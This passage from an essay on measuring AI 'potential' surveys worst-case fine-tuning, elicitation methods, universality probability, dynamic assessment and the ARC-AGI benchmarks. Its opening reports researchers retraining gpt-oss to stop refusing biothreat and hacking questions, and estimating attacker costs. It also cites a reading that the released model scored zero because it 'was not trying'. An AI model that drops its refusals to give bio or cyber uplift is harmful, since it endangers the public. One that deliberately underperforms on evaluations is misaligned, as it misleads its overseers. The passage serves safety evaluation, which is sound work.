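The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High, and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 helped them judge gpt-oss's absolute level. The open models mattered because an attacker could already download them.

The training raised some biology scores considerably. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained model did better than human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to the browser. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the released model scored zero because it was not trying. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and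 scored lower on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The researchers found little extra ability to draw out in cybersecurity. The retrained model did slightly better on professional hacking challenges, but the improvement was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Training the model on successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps added no more than four points. They estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford this when searching published code for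 flaws, but would find it hard to stay unnoticed while making so many attempts on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing rarely found anything useful. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these areas before the study.

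OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with other open models was uneven, because they retrained gpt-oss but not the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken the claim that the release added little risk. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might gain something by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A "worst-case" study can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as its result.

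METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was especially concerned with ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. The older o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA might largely determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the fine-tuning, which it said would have taken too many resources. METR could therefore point out weaknesses in the training but could not show how much further another team could have raised the model's performance.

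Wallace and colleagues also stretch the idea of elicitation when they say they are eliciting the model's maximum capabilities, because training with a budget of more than a million dollars is substantial. Their result is easier to interpret as an estimate of potential ability within a stated development budget. This estimate is arguably more useful for deciding whether to release weights, since an attacker doesn't care whether the model had the ability before training.

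### Elicitation without outside answers

The Latin exercises included correct answers, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement to 80% came from those answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning base models on answers the models had produced themselves. The models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a claim was true, or which of two replies was more helpful and harmless.

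Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the Latin model has to mark 1,000 proposed noun endings as right or wrong. A set of marks gets a high score if the model, shown all the other marks, would find each one easy to predict. This rewards marks that follow a single idea the model already has, such as grammatical correctness. But it would also reward marking everything as right, so the method subtracts a penalty for contradictions, for example when two different answers to the same question are both marked right:

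$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{predictability} - \text{contradictions}$$

Here α sets how much predictability matters. Predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each mark. The search starts from a few random marks, typically eight. At each step the program takes one example, gives it the mark that the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search does not get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished marks or put them into its prompt as examples.

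When the researchers simply asked the base models, the answers were often no better than guessing. Models trained on their own labels scored 77.0% on the maths task, compared with 78.1% for training on the correct labels, and 90.9% on the truth task, compared with 92.0%. For helpfulness and harmlessness they scored 68.0%, better than the 65.5% from training on labels by paid human annotators. Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right about 80% of the time with its own labels, roughly the same as with the correct ones.

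This is good evidence that much of the ability was there before the training, since the researchers supplied no correct answers. They did supply a description of each task and the rules about contradictions. They also could not inspect the original training data of the Llama models they used, so some of the test questions may have been in it. That would suggest that the models were partly remembering the answers, though not that they lacked them. Wen and colleagues also checked whether any mostly correct set of labels would do. The models did worse with labels that were just as accurate but had randomly placed errors.

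The method failed completely on a task that the researchers designed to defeat it. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and decided that this poem was always the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because the concept the researchers had chosen was not "salient" to the model, whose idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The model could very probably spot the word "sun" if asked, but it had no way to find out that this was the task, so the failure isn't evidence that it lacks the ability.

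Results on maths and programming are harder to explain in this way. Wen and colleagues used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and compared it with one trained using high-quality human labels. The two were about equal on average, but the assistant without human labels was better at conversation and safety and worse at maths and code. The researchers suspect the human labels were better for maths and code. In a related test, a model trained on 5,000 human judgements reached 66% accuracy on two difficult sets of comparisons, while most of the others scored close to chance. The human judgements may have taught the model something new or pointed it towards an ability that its own labels had missed.

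## The view that potential is the chance of acquiring an ability over time

An evaluator who takes potential to be the chance of acquiring an ability over time only has to estimate how likely a model is to show the ability reliably by a certain date. This doesn't require knowing whether training teaches the model something new or brings out what was already there.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out this view in 2013. In their account, how likely a machine is to acquire an ability, and how quickly, depends on the distribution of environments. They give separate definitions for interactive and non-interactive machines, and for permanent and temporal potentials. They look most closely at intelligence and universality, which is a machine's capacity to imitate any other machine.

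### A probability with a deadline

Animals acquire many abilities only "to a given degree", as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe put it, so an evaluator first has to choose a level, such as 80% on the Latin test. The evaluator must also choose a deadline and an environment distribution. The following formula is a reconstruction of the idea, not a quotation from their paper:

$$\text{potential}(t) = P(\text{ability} \geq \theta \text{ by time } t \mid E \sim D)$$

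Here θ is the level, t is the deadline, and E is an environment drawn from the distribution D.

Suppose the evaluator allows the Latin model a week of training. There is a 50% chance that the engineers will train it on textbook exercises, a 30% chance that they will use Latin literature without answers, and a 20% chance that they will use nothing relevant. The model's chances of reaching 80% in these environments are 0.9, 0.4 and 0. Its potential is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0, or 57%.

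The 57% is a probability, not a score that any model would get on a Latin test. An evaluator who judges only present performance can train the model for a week and test it, but the result shows only what happened once in one environment. To estimate the 57%, the evaluator would have to train many copies of the original model, each in an environment drawn from the distribution, and count how many reach 80%. The word "potential" therefore adds something, because it describes the original model's prospects rather than the present performance of any one trained copy.

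The owner of a model can estimate its chance of acquiring an ability by training many copies and counting how many succeed. This is impossible with a child, who grows up only once. The experiment would be expensive, since training 100 copies for a week each takes 100 weeks of training. If 57 of them succeeded, the evaluator could be fairly confident only that the true chance lay between about 47% and 67%.

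The probability for a single deadline also doesn't show how quickly the model is likely to acquire the ability. To show this, the evaluator can calculate the probability that the model acquires it within a day, a week, a month and so on, and plot the results as a curve. The average time to acquire the ability would be a simpler summary, but it is infinite if there is any chance that the model never acquires it.

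### Machines that read and machines that act

A non-interactive machine takes input from its environment and produces output, but nothing it does affects the input it gets next. A base model in training is roughly like this, because the text it reads stays the same however well it predicts the next word.

An interactive machine acts, and its surroundings respond. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the usual way to model this, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards. Its performance there is the total reward it can expect:

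$$V = \mathbf{E}[r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots]$$

Interaction makes potential harder to estimate because the agent partly determines its own education. Two agents could spend a year with the same Latin tutor, who corrects a mistake only when asked about it. An agent that asks about everything would receive thousands of corrections, while one that never asks would receive none. The evaluator therefore has to specify how the tutor would respond to anything the agent might do, not just list the lessons. A small difference in the agents' early behaviour can also lead to a large difference in what they learn.

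### Permanent and temporal potential

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe distinguish permanent from temporal potential because a machine can acquire an ability and then lose it. "Temporal" might mean "within a time limit" or "for a time", but their technical report from the previous year used "transitory", which favours "for a time". On this reading, a machine has temporal potential for Latin if it may come to know Latin at some point, and permanent potential if it may come to know Latin and never lose it.

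No test can confirm that a model will never lose an ability, because a model that has kept its Latin for a year could lose it the next day. An evaluator who wants a claim that a test can confirm could specify a fixed period for keeping the ability, such as 1,000 further days of training on other subjects.

Two invented agents, A and B, might learn Latin in any of three environments. In E1 a tutor corrects every answer immediately, in E2 the agent gets one mark a week, and in E3 it only takes part in conversations. A step is one day of lessons. Agent A acquires the ability at step 10 in E1 but loses it after step 80. It acquires the ability at step 100 in E2 and never acquires it in E3. Agent B acquires the ability at step 50 in both E2 and E3 and keeps it, but never acquires it in E1.

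We find an agent's potential by adding up the probabilities of the environments in which it has the ability. The table gives the results for two distributions, each written as the probabilities of E1, E2 and E3 in that order.

| | A, with 0.6/0.2/0.2 | B, with 0.6/0.2/0.2 | A, with 0.2/0.2/0.6 | B, with 0.2/0.2/0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability at step 20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Has the ability at step 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
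| Has the ability at step 90 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Has had it at some time by step 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Acquires it and keeps it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When E1 is the most likely environment, A leads at step 60 by 0.6 to 0.4, but B leads on lasting ability by 0.4 to 0.2. When E3 is most likely, A still leads at step 20 by 0.2 to 0, but B leads at step 60 by 0.8 to 0.2. The agents are the same under both distributions. The claim that A has more potential than B is therefore incomplete until the evaluator specifies a time, a distribution and whether the ability has to last.

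An evaluator could combine speed and likelihood in one score by giving less weight to later success. Suppose each day of delay reduces the value of acquiring the ability by 1%, and we ignore any later loss of the ability. With E3 the most likely environment, A scores about 0.25 and B about 0.48. If the daily reduction is 10% instead, A scores about 0.07 and B about 0.004. The score depends on how heavily the evaluator discounts delay, and a reader who sees only the score won't know this.

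### Choosing the environments

Giving more weight to simpler environments can make the environment distribution less arbitrary. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all environments that a computer could simulate. They gave each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one-thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one-millionth.

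These lengths depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. Barmpalias and Dowe (2012) explain in *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine* that mathematicians usually ignore this because changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. They compare the change to choosing a different coordinate system in geometry.

But a fixed number of bits can matter a great deal, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Twenty extra bits divide it by about a million. Suppose the shortest programs for E1, E2 and E3 take 10, 12 and 12 bits on one universal machine, and 12, 12 and 10 bits on another. If these are the only environments, A leads B by 0.67 to 0.33 at step 60 under the first machine's weights, but B leads by 0.83 to 0.17 under the second's. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*,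 shows that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased without restrictions on the choice of universal machine.

Giving every conceivable environment equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because no system would then have more potential than any other. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, since any lesson that helps in one environment hurts in another. Hibbard also explores how this theorem relates to formal measures of intelligence.

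An evaluator with a practical purpose can choose a distribution more easily. A company that sells language models could base its distribution on how often customers have done different things with earlier models. We would learn little about potential in general from this, and the frequencies might change, but other people could at least check them.

### The objection that a universal machine has every potential

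If any input can count as education, then every universal machine has the potential to do anything a machine can do, memory limits aside. A cheap office computer would then have the same potential as the most advanced language model.

Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability with the proper education "if we ignore speed", and whether humans could too, since they are in a way universal machines themselves. A person with enough paper can follow any program by hand, so someone who knows nothing about chess could play as well as a strong chess program by working through its instructions. But if the program takes a trillion steps to choose a move, a person who completes one step a second would need more than 30,000 years. This person's potential to play good chess in that way within a lifetime is therefore zero.

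Potential can also be defined as the probability that a system will acquire an ability, given how likely each input is. A computer may be able to become good at Latin but be almost certain not to. Suppose the shortest program that makes it good at Latin is 1,000 bits long, which is very short for a program. If a coin toss determines each bit of its input, the chance that the first 1,000 bits are this program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

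Most evaluators are not interested in random bits, so suppose the input always consists of Latin exercises. The office computer and a language model could both run any program, but they differ in how likely they are to learn Latin from this input. The office computer only stores the exercises, so its potential is zero. A language model that learns from them may have a potential of 0.7.

The objection returns if the evaluator chooses a very helpful distribution. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a skilled programmer visits the office computer and installs a Latin program. The computer's potential is then 0.9, higher than the language model's. This figure is correct, but it reflects the programmer more than the computer. Including time and probability therefore keeps the concept from being trivial only if the evaluator reports the distribution and budget along with the result.

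### Chris Wallace's conjecture

The objection also assumes that a universal machine stays universal, but a machine can lose this property as it reads its input. Chris Wallace, a physicist and statistician at Monash University, suspected that, as an individual accumulates information, "with probability 1 he eventually loses 'universality'".

To make this precise, Wallace considered prefix-free machines. On these, no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of another, so the bits alone determine where a program ends. A prefix-free machine is universal if, for every other prefix-free machine, some string of bits makes it imitate that machine from then on. We can call this string a header.

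Suppose someone tosses a coin to produce each bit of the machine's input. After 1,000 tosses, we can treat what remains as a new machine, whose programs are all the inputs that could still follow. The new machine may be universal, or it may be able to do only one thing. The universality probability of the original machine is the chance that it remains universal however long the coin tossing continues.

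One common design shows how a machine can lose universality. The machine counts the zeros at the start of its input until it reaches a 1, and the number of zeros determines which machine on a long list it will imitate. If the input begins 0001, which has a 1 in 16 chance, it imitates machine number 3. If machine number 3 can only add, then from then on the original machine can only add too.

A machine that has lost universality can't regain it. If some later input could make it universal again, a header could begin with that input, so the machine would still be universal now. This makes Wallace's conjecture plausible at first sight. If a machine had a 1% risk of losing universality at every toss, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying universal through 1,000 tosses, and that chance would shrink towards zero as the tosses went on. But the risk might fall over time. If it were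 1/4 at the first stage, 1/8 at the next, then 1/16 and so on, the risks would add up to 1/2, so the machine would have at least an even chance of staying universal forever.

### How Barmpalias and Dowe refuted it

Barmpalias and Dowe proved that the universality probability of every universal prefix-free machine is strictly between 0 and 1. It is less than 1 because the coin tosses can produce a program that makes the machine halt, after which it accepts no more input and can no longer be universal. Such programs must exist, because a universal machine can imitate machines that halt. If one of them is 10 bits long, the first 10 tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it.

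To show that the probability is more than 0, they construct a machine V that is likely to stay universal. They go through all strings of bits in order of length, skipping any that begins with a string already reserved. For each remaining string of s bits, they reserve a string of more than 2s + 2 bits that begins with it, and they make V imitate an ordinary universal machine U after the reserved string.

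There are at most 2ˢ strings of length s. The chance that the coin tosses produce any particular string reserved at this stage is less than 2⁻⁽²ˢ⁺²⁾, so the chance that they produce one of them is at most:

$$2^s \times 2^{-(2s+2)} = 2^{-(s+2)}$$

Adding this up for s = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The probability that the input never begins with a complete reserved string, however long it gets, is therefore at least 1/2. At every point along such an input, at least one reserved string can still be completed, which would make V imitate U. V thus remains universal at every point, so its universality probability is at least 1/2.

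The result carries over to any other universal machine, because that machine can simulate V after reading some header. If the header has 20 bits, the tosses have about a 1 in a million chance of producing it. After the header, the machine has at least an even chance of staying universal, so its universality probability is at least about 1 in 2 million. Even this small lower bound contradicts Wallace's conjecture that the probability was exactly zero.

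Barmpalias and Dowe also credit the computer scientist Leonid Levin with a simpler proof. In Levin's version, the reserved strings are those that a program many bits shorter can describe, such as strings with a very long run of zeros. Coin tosses rarely produce such strings, so a random input will probably never reach one. But the input could always still reach one, because adding a long enough run of zeros makes any string compressible.

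How likely a machine is to stay universal depends heavily on its design. If Barmpalias and Dowe had made V's reserved strings 10 bits longer at every stage, V would have had at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of losing universality by reaching one. They could also have made V halt on nearly every input, which would bring its universality probability close to 0. Universal machines can have a universality probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

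The definition of universality matters too. Some mathematicians use a weaker one, which only requires that a machine can produce every output with a program at most a fixed number of bits longer than any other machine would need. Barmpalias and Dowe describe a machine that meets this definition but uses the first bit of its input to choose between outputs of even and odd length. After reading that bit, it can no longer produce outputs of the other kind, so it loses its universality whatever the input. Wallace's conjecture is true of this machine, although he had the stronger definition in mind.

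### Why no program can calculate the probability

The halting probability is a related number that is easier to understand. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2018) describes it as the chance that a universal machine eventually halts if coin tosses supply its program. Every halting program adds to it according to the program's length, so a 3-bit program adds 1/8 and a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024.

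If we knew the first 100 binary digits of the halting probability, we could tell which programs of 100 bits or fewer halt. We would run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that halt until the total agreed with these digits. Any program of 100 bits or fewer still running then would never halt, because its contribution would make the total too large. Turing proved that no program can tell which programs halt for programs of every length, so no program can calculate all the digits of the halting probability. According to Barmpalias, the first 7,780 digits for one particular machine contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

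We can approximate the halting probability from below by running more programs for longer and adding their contributions, though we never know how close we are. The universality probability is harder to approximate, because to show that a machine is universal we would have to find a header after which it matches U on every input, including inputs on which U runs forever. We would then have to repeat this for everything the machine might already have read.

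Mathematicians measure this kind of difficulty with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can. One oracle determines whether any given ordinary program halts. A second, stronger oracle does the same for programs that consult the first, and a third, stronger still, does so for programs that consult the second. Barmpalias and Dowe showed that even a computer with all three could not calculate the universality probability of a universal machine, only approximate it from above. They also found that the chance of losing universality always equals the halting probability of some universal machine with access to these oracles.

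We can still prove useful facts about a particular machine. For example, we know that V's universality probability is at least 1/2, even though no program can compute all its digits.

### Finite, trained systems

A language model is not, strictly speaking, universal in the sense of this theorem. Turing machines have unlimited memory and as much time as they need, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out, while a trained model has a fixed number of weights and runs on a computer with limited memory. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model will probably keep its ability to learn.

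The proof that the probability is uncomputable does not apply to a finite system. A system with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so a large enough computer could in principle check them all. But even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the exact calculation would take too long, and evaluators have to estimate a model's potential from samples.

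Coin tosses are also a poor model of training, because engineers choose the data and later exercises often build on earlier ones. Barmpalias and Dowe show that for any input a program could generate, some universal machine stays universal while reading it and another does not. We therefore can't tell whether training on such an input preserves universality without knowing which machine is being trained.

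The most important difference is between staying universal and having much potential in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense. After V has read 100 bits without completing a reserved string, the proof guarantees only that some continuation of at least 103 more bits will complete one. The chance that coin tosses produce that continuation is at most about 1 in 10³¹, and the guaranteed continuation gets longer as V reads more. V also never completes a computation on the inputs that keep it universal, because it halts only after a reserved string. Wallace was thinking of an individual who learns things, and a machine like V offers little reassurance about that case.

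The theorem refutes the claim that a universal machine must eventually lose its universality as it accumulates information. But whether a trained system keeps its potential for some ability is an empirical question, and neural networks can become worse at learning as training continues.

### Intelligent or potentially intelligent?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe extend the idea of potential from machines to environments and briefly discuss whether designers should make machines intelligent or potentially intelligent. Turing's child machine is an extreme case of a machine designed for its potential. It would be no use to a publisher that needs its Latin exercises checked tomorrow, but a company that doesn't know what work it will have in five years might prefer it to a machine that is excellent at today's tasks and unable to learn others.

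The contrast is less clear if intelligence includes the ability to learn. On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that starts badly can still score well if it quickly discovers how to earn rewards, because the measure adds up rewards over the whole interaction. Such an agent counts as intelligent even before it knows how to do any of the tasks. If an evaluator trained the same agent first and gave it only a short test afterwards, what it learned during training would count as realised potential. The same learning can therefore count as part of the agent's intelligence or as the realisation of its potential, depending on when the test begins.

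Designers can also tolerate a lower chance of success than parents can. Agent B has a 40% chance of acquiring lasting knowledge of Latin when E1 is the most likely environment. But if a company trains five copies of B, each in an environment drawn independently from that distribution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The company can then copy the successful one and discard the rest. It has to pay for five courses of lessons and find out which copy has learned Latin, whereas a machine with the ability built in would need no lessons.

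## The view that potential is how efficiently a system learns

People who take this view define potential as how efficiently a system learns. They think an evaluator can observe it in an afternoon by giving the system a test that requires it to learn something new and counting how much help or experience it needs. This would take less work than training a hundred copies of a model to see how many learn Latin. They have to assume that a system that learns one new thing quickly will learn others quickly too.

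### Teaching during the test

Psychologists have tested children in this way for decades, under the name of dynamic assessment. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the idea its best-known form in the early 1930s. He described two children who both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old when they work alone. With a little help, such as a leading question, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets no further than problems meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and what they can do with help the zone of proximal development. The gap is four years for the first child and one year for the second, although an ordinary test would give them the same score.

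The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein developed a similar clinical procedure for immigrant children, many of whom had missed years of schooling and did badly on ordinary tests. An examiner tests the child, teaches the strategies that the problems require, and tests again. Feuerstein let examiners adapt their teaching to each child. This helps with planning lessons but makes two children's results hard to compare, because one may have had a better teacher. The American psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione instead gave every child the same series of hints, from vague to explicit, and counted how many the child needed.

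To justify the extra work, dynamic assessment has to predict something that a single test does not. This is hard because ordinary intelligence tests already predict academic performance well, as Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence*. Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg reviewed the research in 1998 and found the approach promising, but did not think psychologists had shown a clear advantage over ordinary tests for the effort involved. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies in 2008 and found that the advantage depended on the circumstances. For example, dynamic assessment predicted achievement better than traditional tests did for pupils with disabilities, and when the examiner's feedback did not depend on the child's answers. This fits the original argument fairly well, since an ordinary score is most likely to mislead when something other than ability has held a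 child back.

### The unreliability of gain scores

An evaluator who tests, teaches and tests again will naturally want to subtract the first score from the second. Unfortunately, the difference is usually less reliable than either score. In psychometrics, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested, with the rest due to chance. If the two tests have equal variances and independent errors, then:

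$$\text{reliability of the gain} = \frac{\text{mean reliability of the tests} - \text{correlation between them}}{1 - \text{correlation between them}}$$

Suppose two tests each have a reliability of 0.9, which is very good, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the gain is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5, so half of the variation in gains is due to chance.

We can see why by setting the variance of each test to 1, of which 0.1 is chance. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what the tests have in common, so the variance of the gain is only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. But the chance errors do not cancel, so their variances add up to 0.2, half the variance of the gain.

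Teaching can succeed even when the reliability of the gain is low. If every pupil really gains exactly ten points, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the reliability of the gain falls to zero, because pupils don't differ in how much they really gained. The average gain could still accurately measure what the lessons achieved, but individual gains couldn't be used to identify which pupils learn best.

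Evaluators can reduce this problem more easily with machines than with children. A child remembers the first test, but engineers can restore a model to its original state and test it as often as they like. If they average the results from four separate sets of questions before training and do the same with four sets after, the chance variance in the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The real variance stays at 0.2, so the reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

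More testing does not remove ceiling effects. The hypothetical Latin model gained 50 points by going from 30% to 80%. A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, however well it learns. If it reaches 99%, it has gained only 9 points but eliminated nine-tenths of its errors, whereas the Latin model eliminated about seven-tenths. Which model learned more depends on whether the evaluator measures points gained or the share of errors eliminated, and the evaluator cannot make that choice from the scores alone.

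Counting hints, as Brown and Campione did, avoids subtracting one score from another. The evaluator sets a level that everyone must reach and measures how much help each person needs to reach it. Most tests of learning in machines follow this pattern, but they measure how much experience a system needs instead of how many hints.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter call ordinary intelligence tests static because they examine what people know and how well they solve one-off problems. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling would do badly on them, and Legg and Hutter think it would be a mistake to call this person unintelligent. In a dynamic test, the tester gives feedback after each problem, and the subject must use it on the next one. Human testers are expensive and may introduce bias, but a program can replace them when the subject is a machine.

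Legg and Hutter reach the idea of learning speed by asking how much time a subject should get to solve a problem. Solving a difficult problem immediately is mostly a sign of experience. Solving it eventually may not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions sometimes works. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

Their formula for universal intelligence writes out the measure mentioned earlier, which gives simpler environments more weight:

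$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its intelligence, and μ is an environment in E, the set of environments that a computer could simulate. As before, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total can't exceed 1, and time enters the formula through this limit.

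For example, suppose an environment has two levers. One gives a reward of 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, and the other gives nothing. An agent that always pulls the rewarding lever earns 1 in total, while an agent that doesn't find it until the third turn has missed 3/4 and can earn at most 1/4.

An agent programmed to pull the right lever would also earn 1. The formula doesn't account for what an agent knew at the start, so fast learning and prior knowledge can produce the same score. The variety of environments reduces this problem, since nobody could prepare an agent for all of them. But the simplest environments carry so much weight that preparing an agent for those alone could still raise its score considerably. The score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the shortest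 program for every one of them.

### The anytime test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn this definition into a practical test. They wanted it to work for humans, other animals and machines, at any level of intelligence and any speed. They also wanted the tester to be able to stop at any time and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

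An hour-long test can't use an environment that responds to an action a million turns later. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that react immediately, distinguish between better and worse agents, and are balanced, so that an agent can't get a good average score by acting at random. They also replace the length of the shortest program with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate.

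The test gives an agent harder environments when it does well and easier ones when it does badly. This helps it distinguish between able agents, which would all succeed in a fixed set of simple environments, and between weak agents, which would all fail in a fixed set of complex ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Two of their four versions of the test take time into account, which matters because an agent that needs very few interactions might think for a day before each one.

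In an early trial in 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards, on a prototype based on this proposal, and the two did about equally well. The environments probably gave people little chance to use the abilities that distinguish them from a simple algorithm, and it's unlikely that the algorithm was as intelligent as they were. A test can therefore measure the wrong kind of learning even if it meets every formal requirement.

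### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to account for prior knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, so a system gets less credit for a skill if it started with most of what it needed or had a great deal of practice. In slightly simplified notation, his measure is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

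T is a task, and the average covers all the tasks in a chosen range. θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and ω is a weight that reflects how much the evaluator values the task. C is a curriculum, a course of experience that brings the system to that level, and p is the probability of that curriculum. P is the system's prior knowledge, E is its experience during the curriculum, and GD is the generalisation difficulty.

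Chollet defines P, E and GD in terms of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. P is the share of this program that the system started with. E is the total relevant new information it received while learning. GD is the share of the program that cannot be obtained from the simplest solution to the training examples.

Suppose two systems both reach 80% on a Latin test with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and the task has a weight of 1. The first has prior knowledge (P) of 0.7, because its developers trained it on Italian and Spanish, and experience (E) of 0.2. Its result is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The second has a P of 0.1 and an E of 0.4, so its result is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8. The first system gets a much lower intelligence score, even though it needed only half as much experience.

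As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these program lengths in general. Finding out how much of a Latin program is already in a language model's weights would be especially hard. Chollet worked around this by designing puzzles that require very little prior knowledge, so P should be small and roughly equal for everyone.

He released these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

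The puzzles did not keep prior knowledge equal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train a model on the successful reasoning. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the right colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt did not include the colour key. The model's training data had clearly included the format, though not necessarily the test puzzles.

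### What an agent must discover in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with small games. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, has 135 of these games, or environments, only 25 of which are public. At each turn the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last action or select a cell.

The agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the keys do, which part of the picture it controls, how the objects affect each other, and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

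Legg and Hutter warned that if a tester uses rewards instead of instructions, it becomes hard to separate solving a task from working out what the task is. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure both, so a score can't show whether an agent failed because it never understood the goal or because it understood the goal but planned badly.

The foundation checked that random play would rarely solve a level. It aimed for no more than one success in 10,000 attempts, though it was less strict about opening levels. An agent therefore starts with almost no ability at a game, and the evaluator can judge its learning without subtracting an earlier score.

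### Counting actions

To obtain a human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed it, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments does not mean that any one person solved them all. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a typical player's performance.

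The agent's score on a level depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here h is the human baseline, a is the agent's number of actions, and S is the score. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 25%. The cap of 1.15 keeps an unintended shortcut on one level from distorting the average. To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, since by then it could earn at most 4% for the level.

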